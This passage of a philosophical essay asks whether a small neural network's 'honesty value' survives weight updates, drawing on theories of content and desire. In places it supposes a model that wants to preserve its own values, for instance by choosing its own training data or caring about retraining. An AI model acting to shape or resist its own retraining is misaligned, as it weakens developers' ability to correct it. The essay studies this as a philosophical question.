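However, unit v also responds a little to benefit, so a dishonest option with b = 5 gives v = 1.0, the same as the honest option A. If v's content is whatever reliably activates it, then v represents "honest or extremely beneficial", and its response to the dishonest option isn't a mistake. This is the *disjunction problem*. Fodor's solution was that mistaken causes depend on the correct one. Horses on dark nights cause occurrences of COW only because cows do, and not the other way round. The test network's weights contain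 no such dependence. With the h-to-v weight set to zero, v still responds to benefit, and with the b-to-v weight set to zero, it still responds to honesty. The *Meaning Holism* entry finds that none of the proposed solutions convincingly excludes errors from the content.

Bilgrami raises another objection, using an example from Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in Paris believing "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London and comes to believe "London is not pretty", without realizing that it is the same city. If content is only what a symbol tracks, Pierre's beliefs contradict each other, although he is perfectly logical. Fodor replied that Pierre has two mental symbols for one city. But the puzzle can also arise with a single name, for instance if someone thinks that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman are different people. We suppose that such a person has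 two symbols because of how they reason, so Fodor's reply depends on functional role.

The limit that matters most for values is that covariation doesn't distinguish valuing something from merely detecting it. We can change v's outgoing weight and leave its incoming weights alone:

| Outgoing weight of v | Score of A (honest) | Score of B (beneficial) | Score of an option with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
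| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

In all three rows, v covaries with honesty in the same way. The second row is the case from the discussion of Lewis, in which v detects honesty but the network does not value it. In the third, v counts so heavily against honesty that A loses even to an option with no merits. Covariation may settle that v is about honesty, but only v's effects settle whether the network values, ignores or avoids honesty.

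Fodor never meant covariation to determine both what a state is about and which attitude it is, so this isn't an objection to him. On his theory, as Jacob describes it, having an attitude toward some content means standing in the right computational relation to a symbol with that content. An atomist about content can therefore still be a functionalist about belief and desire, and Block also recognizes this combination. Holism then threatens the claim that the state is a valuing, but what is valued stays fixed.

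### Functions fixed by history

If a state's history determines its content, that content can also stay the same when the state's connections change. Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but organisms kept producing them only because the pumping was useful. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even when disease prevents it from pumping. The theory allows for error in the same way. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its fly detector has misfired, because catching food explains why frogs have the detector. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the approach to functions that come from learning by feedback.

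Neural networks seem to suit the theory, because training is a kind of selection. Suppose training produced the test network by correcting it whenever it ranked a dishonest option above an honest one. Unit v has its weights because raising the scores of honest options reduced the error, so raising those scores is v's function. How much v reduced the error depended on u and everything else in the network at the time, but no later update can alter that history, so Change 1 leaves v's function as it was.

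The theory also has consequences that are hard to accept. If a corrupted file swaps v's incoming weights, the result is Change 4. Because of its history, v still has the function of favoring honesty, so it is malfunctioning when it makes the network favor benefit. If a random number generator happened to produce the original weights, v would have no function, although the network would behave like the trained one. Millikan accepted the parallel conclusion that a physical double of a person, formed by chance, would have no beliefs or intentions. Two identical network files could therefore differ in whether they contain any values, and nobody could find out by examining them.

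Further training raises a different problem because it can give a state a new function. Suppose developers start rewarding beneficial options instead, and each update lowers v's h-weight by 0.1 and raises its b-weight by 0.1. After four updates both weights are 0.6, and after eight their values have swapped, as in Change 4. This time the swap isn't a malfunction, because training selected the new weights. Unit v must have acquired a new function during these updates, but the theory doesn't determine when. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that functions depend on *recent* selection, which explains how an organ can lose an old function. But his proposal needs a cutoff for what counts as recent, much like needing a limit on how far a flip point may move.

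Fodor strongly opposed the historical approach. His best-known argument is that selection can't distinguish between properties that always occurred together. If every small dark moving thing in a frog's past was a fly, detecting small dark things helped its ancestors just as much as detecting flies. Training has the same problem. If every honest option in the training data also looked honest, and every dishonest one looked dishonest, the network would have received the same numbers and corrections whichever property h measured. The best reply is to ask which property explains the corrections. Honesty explains them if someone checked the facts before setting the targets. But if a rater approved whatever seemed honest, looking honest explains them, and v never had the function of favoring honesty.

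### Same weights, different surroundings

After Change 5, a convincing lie with no benefit scores 2.1 instead of 0, which is enough to beat B.

The honesty value arguably survives because the network itself hasn't changed. Every intervention on v has the same result as before, and the flip point is the same. Similarly, someone who values honesty and moves to a town full of skilled liars still values honesty but trusts the wrong people. On this view, Change 5 has made the network less accurate without changing its values. The historical theory implies the same, provided that the original training rewarded real honesty, because unit v still has the function of favoring honest options even though it now often fails to do so.

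But the person in the town of liars would withdraw their trust if they found out about a lie, and the test network could not. It receives only h and b, so a convincing lie and an honest statement with the same benefit are the same input to it, and no further information could lead it to treat them differently. Suppose it had a third input c, which is 1 when a fact-check exposes a lie and 0 otherwise, and that v = ReLU(1.0h + 0.2b − 2.0c). A convincing lie would still score 2.1 until someone exposed it, and 0.1 afterwards. It would then be much more reasonable to describe the network as valuing honesty and being deceived. The network's response to c is part of its narrow role, so the narrow role can be evidence about what a network values, even if it doesn't settle the matter alone.

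The value is arguably lost, because a value is a tendency to favor certain outcomes, and outcomes are in the world. The network used to favor honest options and now favors convincing ones. Atomism also implies that the value is lost, because v now covaries with looking honest. A developer who relied on the network to choose honest answers would get lies, even though v's narrow role was intact.

Time complicates both verdicts. Burge later discussed a traveler who is moved to Twin Earth without knowing it. At first the traveler's word "water" still refers to H₂O, but after years among XYZ it plausibly refers to XYZ. Change 5 could work the same way. If training resumes with the rater's approval as its target, v's weights may hardly move, since they already produce the approved choices, but the rater's approval would now be the reason they stay as they are. On a theory that bases function on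 recent selection, v could in time acquire the function of favoring what looks honest, with almost no change in the network.

The wide verdict is better supported for the test network, which has no means of correcting h. Only the connection between h and honesty made v an *honesty* value, and that connection is gone. A two-factor theorist can accept this and add that v's narrow role, favoring whatever h tracks, has stayed the same. That narrow role is enough for comparing a network before and after an update, as long as h and b go on measuring the same things. But the surroundings often change along with the weights, because developers bring in new data and new raters. Comparing weights, or activations on the same input numbers, can't detect such a change. To detect it, a developer has to give the network options whose honesty someone has established independently of h, and see whether the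 convincing lies still score 0.

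## The holism objection and the first replies, 1983–1995

If all of v's relations help to make it an honesty value, the network loses that value at Change 1, whether or not v's role extends into the world. Philosophers raised the same objection to theories that explain beliefs and meanings by their roles, and several possible answers for networks first appeared in that debate.

### If every relation counts

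In *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, Block (1993) states the objection with an example. One person infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", and another doesn't. If a word's meaning includes every inference that involves it, the two people mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". When one accepts "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and the other rejects it, they aren't disagreeing, because they have different claims in mind. Nobody can change their mind either, because the claim they reject today isn't the one they accepted yesterday. Even agreement becomes rare, because any two people differ in some belief connected with snakes.

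Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, states the extreme version of holism exactly. Let Q(t) be the set of all of a person's thoughts at time t. On this view, a thought in Q(t) can be the same as a thought in Q(t′) only if Q(t) = Q(t′), so acquiring one new belief replaces all the old ones. Ludwig argues that this view contradicts itself and doubts that anyone ever seriously held it. Still, critics of holism often seem to have something like it in mind, and a strict functionalist about networks is committed to a very similar view about values.

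Block's encyclopedia entry on holism gives a version of the objection that applies to desires as well as beliefs. One person in pain says "damn" and another says "darn". The difference can matter to them, for instance if one has a policy of avoiding the stronger word, so a theory of the whole mind has to mention it. But then their pains have different roles, and so do their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires, so the two people share no mental states. By the same reasoning, if developers trained one of two identical language models to end its letters with "Best wishes" instead of "Kind regards", the two models would no longer have any values in common.

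The objection is hard to dismiss because a belief's connections to other beliefs sometimes seem to matter. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman who was gradually losing her memory. She had known about the assassination of President McKinley since her youth. Near the end of her life she still said that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It seems wrong to say that she still believed it. In the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich uses such cases to suggest that how we describe someone's belief depends partly on their other beliefs.

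A language model could end up like Mrs T. Suppose it keeps producing the sentence "Honesty matters" while further training gradually removes all the related behavior and abilities. The model stops avoiding false statements, then stops recognizing lies as lies. Eventually it no longer values honesty, though it didn't lose the value at any single update.

But the case doesn't show that every relation counts. Mrs T could have forgotten an old address and still clearly believed that McKinley was assassinated. Instead, she forgot that assassinated people are dead, which is much more closely related to that belief.

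### From some relations to all of them

In 1991, Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, reconstructed the argument that is supposed to lead from some relations to all of them:

1. Some of an expression's inferential relations help to fix its meaning.
2. No principled line divides the relations that help to fix its meaning from those that don't.
3. Therefore, all of its inferential relations help to fix its meaning.

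For values, the first premise would be that some of a state's causes and effects help to make it an honesty value, which few functionalists would deny. The second would be that no principled line separates these from the state's other causes and effects. The conclusion would be that all of its causes and effects help to make it an honesty value.

The second step depends on the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An *analytic* statement is true purely because of what its words mean, as "Bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. The truth of a *synthetic* statement, such as "Bachelors dislike commitment", also depends on what the world is like. If the distinction is sound, it provides the missing way to separate inferences that help fix a word's meaning from inferences that only reflect what people may believe about the things it refers to. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried"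 is of the first kind, and the inference to "dislikes commitment" is of the second.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Part of his case was that an experiment never tests a statement alone, but only together with many background assumptions. When the result is unexpected, scientists can revise any of these, even assumptions from logic or mathematics. This makes it hard to identify statements that are immune to revision because of their meaning alone. Fodor and Lepore also point out a danger of circularity. If we define a word's meaning by its analytic inferences, and analytic inferences as those that meaning guarantees, we have explained neither.

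Errors in training raise a similar difficulty. After Change 2, B beats A by 2.2 to 2.1. Suppose the target says that A should win. Any of these repairs would be enough:

| Repair after Change 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the h-to-v weight from 1.0 to 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Lower the b-to-v weight from 0.2 to 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Raise v's outgoing weight from 2 to 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.24 |
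| Lower the b-to-u weight from 1.8 to 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The error doesn't show which weight was wrong, and nothing in the network labels the first three weights as part of the honesty value and the fourth as part of its surroundings. Anyone who wants to divide them that way needs a reason from outside the network.

### Why the last step fails

Even if no principled line exists, the conclusion doesn't follow. Block observes that no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but nobody concludes that every man is bald. Fodor and Lepore themselves describe the argument as a slippery slope, a form of argument known for leading from true premises to false conclusions.

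Block nevertheless thinks the argument has some merit, and the comparison with baldness suggests why. We know to count hairs when we judge whether someone is bald, even if we can't say how few are enough, but we don't yet know what to count when we compare functional roles. Unit v's response to h and its competition with u are different kinds of relation, and we have no ready ranking of how much each matters to valuing honesty. Block reports that years of discussion had produced no proposal for a functional property that all and only pains share. So the argument doesn't establish holism, but anyone who rejects its conclusion still has to say which relations count and why.

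The three-step argument has another gap, even if every relation counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a change in what determines a meaning need not change the meaning. Every vote helps determine who wins an election, but changing one vote usually doesn't change the winner. In the test network, all six weights help determine whether A beats B, and A still wins after Change 1. A functionalist could therefore accept that a state's total role settles which value it is, but deny that every difference in total role makes it a different value. The strict view needs that further claim, which the argument does not support.

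A person's desires lead to action only in combination with their other attitudes, so nobody can predict what they will do from one desire alone. Ludwig argues that this is because adding another attitude can always change the resulting action, not because the content of desires is holistic. Much the same could be true of v's flip point. We have to know about u to predict the choice, but it doesn't follow that v becomes a different value whenever u changes.

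### Three replies from the 1990s

Fodor and Lepore also argued that meanings can't be inferential roles because the two combine differently. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But someone might believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing that brown things or cows are generally dangerous, so part of the phrase's total role doesn't seem to come from the roles of its words. They argued that only analytic inferences combine in the right way, and that Quine had ruled those out. Block replied that the role of "cow" can include "dangerous if brown", in which case total roles do combine, and that only someone who already rejects holism would object. Values don't combine into larger values as words combine into phrases, so this dispute matters less here than the replies to the demand for a line between the inferences that fix meaning and those that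 don't.

Block answered by using the two factors of his theory for different purposes. He accepted that a thought's narrow role is holistic, but he used its wide content to decide whether people agree or have changed their minds. He compared this to classifying computations by the function they compute, by the algorithm they use, or by how a machine implements the algorithm. We can likewise sort bathtubs by shape and decoration, or by price and durability.

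This view fits networks well, because some updates leave every score of the test network unchanged but move v's flip point. A customer who only uses the scores can treat the updated network as the same one, but an engineer who plans to weaken v can't. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* takes a similar view of scientific concepts, whose content we can individuate in different ways depending on what we want to study. The drawback is that we can't say whether the network still has the same value until we specify why we want to know.

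Block also argues that ordinary learning changes narrow content. One twin grows up in a community that uses "grug" for beer, and the other in a community that uses it for whiskey. At ten, the difference hasn't affected either child, so "grug" has the same narrow content for both. By twelve, one knows that grug is beer and the other knows that it is whiskey. The narrow contents now seem to differ, so at least one must have changed. We could apply the same argument to two copies of the test network by raising the b-to-u weight to 1.1 in one and lowering it to 0.9 in the other. If the copies now have different honesty values, at least one update changed the value. But a difference is much less plausible here than with beer and whiskey, because two people can both value honesty while giving slightly different weight to benefit.

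In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, Boghossian (1993) thought that only a non-holistic theory was plausible. He distinguished an expression's total inferential role from the part that gives it its meaning, and argued that this part needn't consist of analytic inferences. Perhaps nobody means *dog* by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "x is an animal" from "x is a dog". This requires them to regard the inference as valid, but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid, let alone that its meaning makes it valid. So even if Quine's attack on analytic truth succeeds, some inferences could still be essential to meaning.

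Similarly, to value honesty, a network may have to treat honest options as better, whether or not they are. So we can pick out a core role without first finding truths about honesty that are immune to revision. We do need a reason to include some causes and effects and leave out others. That reason could come from psychology or from what we want the concept to do. Boghossian's reply shows that looking for a core role isn't hopeless, but it doesn't identify one, and he admitted that nobody had come close to doing so for meanings.

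*In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) replied to Fodor and Lepore that holism has the problems they describe in principle but can avoid them in practice. Networks might avoid them, for example, because most updates make differences too small to matter for any decision people have to make.

Another reply is to consider only the relations that matter in a particular situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of Bilgrami's on which two people may associate very different beliefs with sugar, but when one offers the other some for their coffee, only a few of those beliefs are relevant, and they probably share them. In the test network, if none of the options brings any benefit, the score is 2.1h both originally and after Changes 1 and 2, so v's role in those choices stays exactly the same. But after Change 4 the score is 0.5h, which still ranks the more honest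 option first, so anyone who tested only these choices would miss the one change that turned v from honesty to benefit. In practice, this reply therefore depends on choosing situations in which the important differences would show.

### How strongly a value counts

These arguments apply less neatly to values in one respect. People can believe the same thing with different degrees of confidence, and their confidence doesn't seem to be part of what they believe. With values, how strongly someone holds them matters as well as what they value. Someone who would lie for a small discount and someone who would go to prison rather than lie both value honesty, but a developer choosing between two models with those dispositions would care a great deal about the difference.

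Block's appeal to wide content therefore secures less for values than for beliefs. It can explain why a state is still about honesty after an update, but not whether honesty still counts for as much. Strength against rivals is part of a value's role, and it depends on the rivals too. As long as h and b are never negative, the test network's scores give an exchange rate between the two:

| | Score | Benefit that offsets one unit of honesty |
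|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1h + 1.4b | 1.5 |
| Change 1 | 2.1h + 1.5b | 1.4 |
| Change 2 | 2.1h + 2.2b | 0.95 |
| Change 3 | 2.1h + 1.4b | 1.5 |
| Change 4 | 0.5h + 3.0b | 0.17 |

Change 5 leaves the rate at 1.5 but alters what h stands for.

This makes holism harder to avoid. The inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" looks like an extra belief that we could leave out of the meaning of "snake". It is harder to leave the competition between honesty and benefit out of an account of either value, because a state that could never outweigh anything would hardly be a value. The competition also complicates Ludwig's distinction between what a state is and what it leads to in combination with others, because part of what we want to know about a value is how it fares in combination.

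We also can't tell from the exchange rate which value changed. Lowering v's outgoing weight from 2 to 1.8 brings the rate to about 1.4, the same as Change 1. In one case we would naturally say that the network values honesty less, and in the other that it values benefit more, but the trade-off is almost identical. An intervention on v can distinguish the two changes, since v now adds 1.8 to A's score instead of 2.0. But for someone who cares only about which option wins, there may be little difference between them.

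### Accepting that values change at every update

The remaining option is to accept that training changes every value at every update, and to ask how much each one changes. This removes the contradiction between the three claims in the first section, because "some values survive some updates" becomes "some values change only slightly". Block and Harman did the same for meanings, replacing "same or different" with degrees of similarity. Block compares this to replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. A person can be confident of each of a hundred claims but doubt that all hundred are true, which seems contradictory only if every claim must be either believed or disbelieved. Block concedes that nobody has specified the dimensions along which meanings are similar.

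Accepting this causes problems whenever people rely on the phrase "the same value". Suppose a developer promises customers that an update won't remove a model's honesty value. Read strictly, the promise is impossible to keep. Promising instead that no update will move the exchange rate by more than 0.1 wouldn't be enough, because eight updates like Change 1 would each stay within that limit but together amount to Change 2, after which B wins. A useful promise would limit the total distance from a named version of the model.

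An auditor has to decide which distance to measure. Suppose the auditor approves the original network and the developer then makes Change 2. The response of v to honesty hasn't changed, but the exchange rate has fallen by more than a third and the choice between A and B has reversed. The developer and the auditor could each pick a true description that suits them, so they have to agree on a measure beforehand. They also have to agree on a limit, because the model either passes or fails. The holist, who declined to draw a line between same and different, therefore still needs one between close enough and too far. Anyone who defines the value by a core role has to make similar choices, but the holist can change the limit to suit the risk without having to claim that the value itself appears or disappears there.

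Explanations of a single network's behavior are easier to repair. Suppose a model refuses in June to falsify a record, and we explain the refusal by the honesty value it acquired in January. A holist can say that many updates turned the January state into a slightly different one, which caused the refusal. That account doesn't seem to leave out anything important.

Holism has more difficulty with general explanations. Fodor and Lepore objected that it rules out psychological laws such as "The belief that one is in immediate danger causes release of adrenalin", because no two people share exactly that belief. Block replied that laws can cover all beliefs or goals without naming any. For example, anyone who wants a goal and believes that some action is required for it will try to perform that action. Two people can obey this law without having the same goal. He compared the claim about adrenalin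 to "Large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which may be true but doesn't belong among the laws of physics.

That may be good enough for psychology as a science, but developers mostly need claims like the one about the rocks. They want to know whether models that value honesty will refuse to falsify records, and they can't learn that from a law about all goals until they have decided which states count as valuing honesty.

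## Which part of the role makes a state a value

We could decide which states count as valuing honesty by considering only part of each state's role and letting the rest vary. For word meanings, philosophers call this approach *molecularism*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the meaning of "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die" but not on most other words. A molecularist about values would say that a state is an honesty value if it has a certain *core role*, the part of its total role that makes it an honesty value. The value then stays the same through any update that preserves the core role.

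Critics often argue that molecularism is an unstable position between atomism and holism. Quine's attack on analytic truth seemed to rule out the only principled way to separate the connections that determine a state's content from those that don't, so molecularists have looked for other ways.

### Drawing the line without analytic truths

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) defines a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess the concept "and", someone must find the inference from "p and q" to "p" compelling without needing a further reason. A parallel condition for valuing honesty might be that a system favors an option once it registers that the option is honest, without first working out that honesty will bring something else. This condition is plausible, but we chose it by thinking about honesty, and someone else might choose a different one.

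Fodor defined the relations in dispute psychologically, as claims that a person *takes* to bear on whether a belief is true. Pacherie (1997), in *Faut-il avoir peur du holisme sémantique?*, argues that a psychological distinction is therefore enough. We only need to separate the links that a system treats as analytic from those it treats as synthetic.

Her test is how people would revise a claim. If some tigers turned out to have no stripes, we would replace "All tigers are striped" with "Most tigers are striped". If some of the things we call tigers turned out to be robots, we would say that they weren't tigers, rather than that most tigers are animals. So we treat the link between tigers and animals as if it were analytic. Stripes still matter somewhat to the concept because they are a good sign that something is a tiger, while the rheumatism of one tiger at the Vincennes zoo doesn't matter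 at all.

We can try Pacherie's test on the version of the test network with a fact-check input c, where v = ReLU(1.0h + 0.2b − 2.0c). An option with h = 1 and b = 1 gives v = 1.2. If we remove the benefit, v falls to 1.0, as if the option were a less typical case. If a fact-check exposes a lie (c = 1), v falls to zero and stays there unless b exceeds 5. The network rules out an exposed lie much as we rule out a robot tiger as a tiger. But training could shrink the weight on c from −2.0 to −1.0, and the same exposed lie would then give v = 0.2. Training would have changed what the network rules out, and Pacherie's test can't settle whether the value is still the same.

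She has a further reason to trust the line for human concepts. Developmental psychologists have proposed that children are predisposed to notice the causal relations that hold a domain together, such as those that make an animal's traits occur together. On her view, a link matters more to a concept the more closely it reflects that causal structure. A network may not have these predispositions, but the idea that a core should follow causal structure doesn't depend on them.

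In *Coming to Our Senses* (1996), Michael Devitt says we attribute meanings to explain what people do and to learn about the world from what they say. He argues that the relations that make up a meaning are the ones that serve these purposes. Which relations do so is an empirical question, and answering it doesn't require any truths that hold by meaning alone. To apply this approach to values, we would have to ask why people attribute them, and they do so for several reasons.

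### Acting on what one believes

Philosophers have worked out possible core roles in most detail for desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoy the thought of it, consider it a good idea and keep thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes some theories that each treat one of these effects as essential, and others that require enough of them together.

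According to the most widely held theory, a state is a desire because of its role in producing action. In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This wrongly implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) and later work, Michael Smith defended a version in which to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Smith's paper describe such a role as simply a bunch of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs.

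A language model that begins every answer with "To be honest" has a verbal habit, like a stutter, which doesn't show that it values honesty. A model with an honesty value in Smith's sense would consult a source when it believed that doing so would make its answer accurate, and would stop if it learned that the source was unreliable. An update that changes only a model's beliefs about how to achieve what it values can therefore change its behavior a great deal without changing its values.

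The test network has no beliefs about means, so it fits only the simplest version of the theory. Systems that plan come closer to fitting the more complex versions. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something like acting for reasons.

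Smith's clause still covers some dispositions that aren't desires. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and becomes so nervous that she serves that way. Likewise, a warning in a model's instructions might make the model more likely to commit the error it describes. An update that fixed this would remove a disposition that fits Smith's clause, but it would be odd to say that the model used to value making the error.

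### Driving what one learns

Timothy Schroeder proposed a very different core in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his theory, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious kind that makes us more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. His evidence comes from neuroscience, where the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system appears to be a common cause of the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that go with desire. Carolyn Morillo had concluded that the activity of this system is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder thinks the activity causes pleasure but is not itself pleasure. The *Desire* entry supports this by reporting that some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the system, and that rats deprived of it can still enjoy tastes. Schroeder thinks the system's output is learning, so a creature that could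 neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in this way.

Schroeder's definition requires the system's own representations to drive the learning, so reinforcement learning fits it less well than it first appears to. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards some of a network's outputs and adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. In a common arrangement for language models, a separate network called a reward model reads and scores each answer, and a training program then adjusts the language model. If anything in this arrangement represents honesty and uses that representation to drive learning, it is the reward model and the training program together, not the language model.

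The match is worse after training. Developers usually fix the weights before they release a model, and the released model runs without the reward model. A sleeping person isn't learning from rewards either, but they still have the mechanism for it and will use it again when they wake, whereas the released model has no such mechanism.

A defender of the theory could accept that released models have no values at all, even one that refuses every bribe to falsify a record. Alternatively, we could attribute to a released model the desires that would drive its learning if training resumed. But these depend on which reward model the developers attach, so the same weights would contain an honesty value with one reward model and a desire to please with another. A more promising idea is to look for learning that doesn't change the weights, since language models can adapt to what happened earlier in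 a conversation. If a model repeated certain moves because it represented their results as honest, it would be doing something close to what Schroeder describes. Only experiments could establish whether a given model does this.

Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, raises the more general worry that states could drive reinforcement learning even if there were no desires in the ordinary sense. Schroeder's core seems a poor guide to what a released model will do. It is more useful for predicting how further training would change the model, which depends directly on what drives the learning.

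### Wanting to go on wanting

Smith and Schroeder both give accounts of wanting, but people sometimes want what they don't value. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always gives in to his desire for the drug. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. The addict desires the drug but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. Lewis used the noun "value" for the thing valued, such as honesty, and defined it as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

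The *Desire* entry points out that Lewis needs the second desire to be intrinsic, meaning held at least partly for its own sake. Many desires about desires aren't intrinsic. Someone woken by a drunk in the street may want not to act on the urge to yell, but only because they fear the drunk would throw a rock through the window. Similarly, a model that wanted to stay honest only because developers retrain dishonest models wouldn't value honesty in Lewis's sense.

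On this account, the test network has no values, because nothing in it favors its own tendency to favor honesty. A larger system might have values. For example, if it could choose the data for its next round of training, it might pick the examples most likely to keep it honest, even if no reward depended on the choice.

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, combines a condition of this kind with several others. He is interested in *cares*, the attitudes at the bottom of a person's motives. Katya wants to catch a bus in order to get to class, pass chemistry and become a doctor, and she wants to be a doctor because she cares about relieving suffering. A care has four kinds of effect:

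- *Motivation*: the person wants the thing for its own sake.
- *Commitment*: the person also wants, for its own sake, to go on caring about it.
- *Evaluation*: the person tends to judge that the thing is good or that there is reason to pursue it.
- *Emotion*: the person tends to feel fear when the thing is under threat, joy when it does well and sadness when it suffers a setback.

Sripada illustrates commitment with a pill that would erase a care. Someone who cares might still decide to take it, all things considered, but someone completely indifferent to losing the care didn't really have it. He also accepts that people can be wrong about what they care about. A man with a puritanical upbringing may sincerely believe that he cares about sexual propriety when he actually cares about pleasing his family. If the same holds for language models, a model's reports about its values are at best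 evidence of what it values.

For Sripada, a state without this set of dispositions isn't a care, but a care's dispositions may never show. A poison is still a poison if the victim takes an antidote, and something can block a care in the same way. Training might therefore block a value without removing it. Suppose we add a gate g to the test network, so that score = 2gv + u, and some instruction sets g to 0. A now scores 0.1 and B scores 1.0, but v's disposition to favor honesty is arguably intact, since opening the gate restores it. Setting v's outgoing weight to zero gives the same scores, and we said earlier that the network then no longer values honesty. But restoring the weight would bring the value back too. The difference is that the gate can open again without further training, so relying on the gate is riskier for a developer than zeroing the weight.

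The four accounts disagree about many changes to a larger model. Suppose a language model, still in training, values honesty by all four standards:

| What changes | Smith | Schroeder | Lewis | Sripada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that a source is unreliable and stops using it | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Developers attach a reward model that favors pleasing answers, but haven't adjusted any of the language model's weights yet | kept | lost | kept | kept |
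| The model makes the same choices but no longer favors staying honest | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| The model stops acting honestly but still wants to want honesty | lost | kept | kept | lost |

Sripada's verdict in the last row assumes that the motivation is gone, not just blocked. A theory that requires only enough of the features on a list, such as Lewis's from 1972, might count the value as kept. Ordinary tests of honesty would not detect the loss in the third row, because the model's answers would be as honest as before. The loss would show only when the model's honesty was itself at risk, such as in a choice about further training.

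### Outweighed or gone

Change 2 strengthened u's response to benefit until the honest option A narrowly lost to B. One can argue that the honesty value survives, because a desire can persist without leading to action. Burdman notes that we can't read the strength of a desire directly from behavior, because a strong desire may lose to a stronger one. Janet, in the *Desire* entry, can want a mango without going to the shop if she wants to stay at home even more. Smith's definition therefore needs the qualification "all else being equal". When two options bring the same benefit, the test network still picks the more honest one after Change 2.

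Also, Change 2 altered only a weight into u. If the honesty value is destroyed when benefit outweighs it, then changing how much the network values benefit has destroyed a different value. Similarly, a child stops being the tallest in a class when a taller one joins, even though the first child's height hasn't changed.

We can also measure how often v still decides the outcome. Suppose we draw pairs of options at random, with h and b each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and count how often switching v off would reverse the choice:

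| | Choices that depend on v |
|---|---|
| Original | 28% |
| Change 1 | 27% |
| Change 2 | 22% |
| Change 4 | 2% |

By this measure, Change 2 reduces v's influence by about a fifth, while Change 4 nearly eliminates it. The reversal between A and B makes Change 2 look more drastic than it is.

The opposing argument is that a value partly consists in its priority. Someone who says they value honesty but would lie for a penny doesn't value it in any ordinary sense, even if they tell the truth when nothing is at stake. Raising the b-to-u weight to 18 makes the test network behave like this person. Unit v still adds 2.0 to A's score, but an honest option with no benefit now scores lower than any dishonest one with a benefit above about 0.11, and fewer than 4% of random choices depend on v. Telling a customer that this network values honesty would be misleading.

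But if a value's exact priority were part of its core, holism would return, since even Change 1 lowers the priority of honesty. We could avoid this by putting only a minimum priority into the core, such as requiring v to decide at least 10% of some agreed set of choices. Change 2 would pass easily, and the network with a weight of 18 would fail. Both the 10% figure and the set of choices are conventions, but they at least make explicit how much honesty has to matter.

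Some values, however, are about priority. "Never deceive a customer for profit" ranks one thing above another, and a single profitable deception breaks it. If the developers trained the network to put full honesty before full benefit, the choice between A and B is the case they cared about. The weight of 1.7, at which A and B tie, then marks a real boundary for a value we could call *honesty before benefit*. Change 2 destroys that value, but the plain honesty value remains, though weaker relative to its rival.

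A value can be strong in ways other than priority. Burdman adds how intensely someone feels a desire, how much it shapes their learning, how often it returns and how well it holds up against things that might undermine it. Someone who wants a war to end may think about it every day and do nothing, because nothing they could do would help. The *Desire* entry describes a person who wants a child to do well but does less about it when tired, without wanting it any less. So if a model is honest slightly less often under some instructions than under others, that doesn't by itself show a weaker value. Change 2 also doesn't show whether an honesty value can withstand further training, which is a separate question.

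### What the attribution is for

Burdman thinks that none of these dimensions is privileged in itself, and that we can choose between them only on practical grounds. The same seems true of the rival cores. To predict a model's next answer, we need to know something like Smith's dispositions and the strength of competing dispositions, but whether the model would want to remain honest hardly matters.

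Sripada developed his account for a different purpose, to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. He discusses Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but spontaneously lies to protect him. Huck seems to deserve praise, and Sripada explains this by saying that the lie expresses how much Huck cares about Jim. Critics also judge the account by whether it gets responsibility right. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that it implies people are responsible for their relapses while they are struggling to recover. That is a good reason to revise a theory of blame, but it doesn't affect whether the account predicts what anyone will do.

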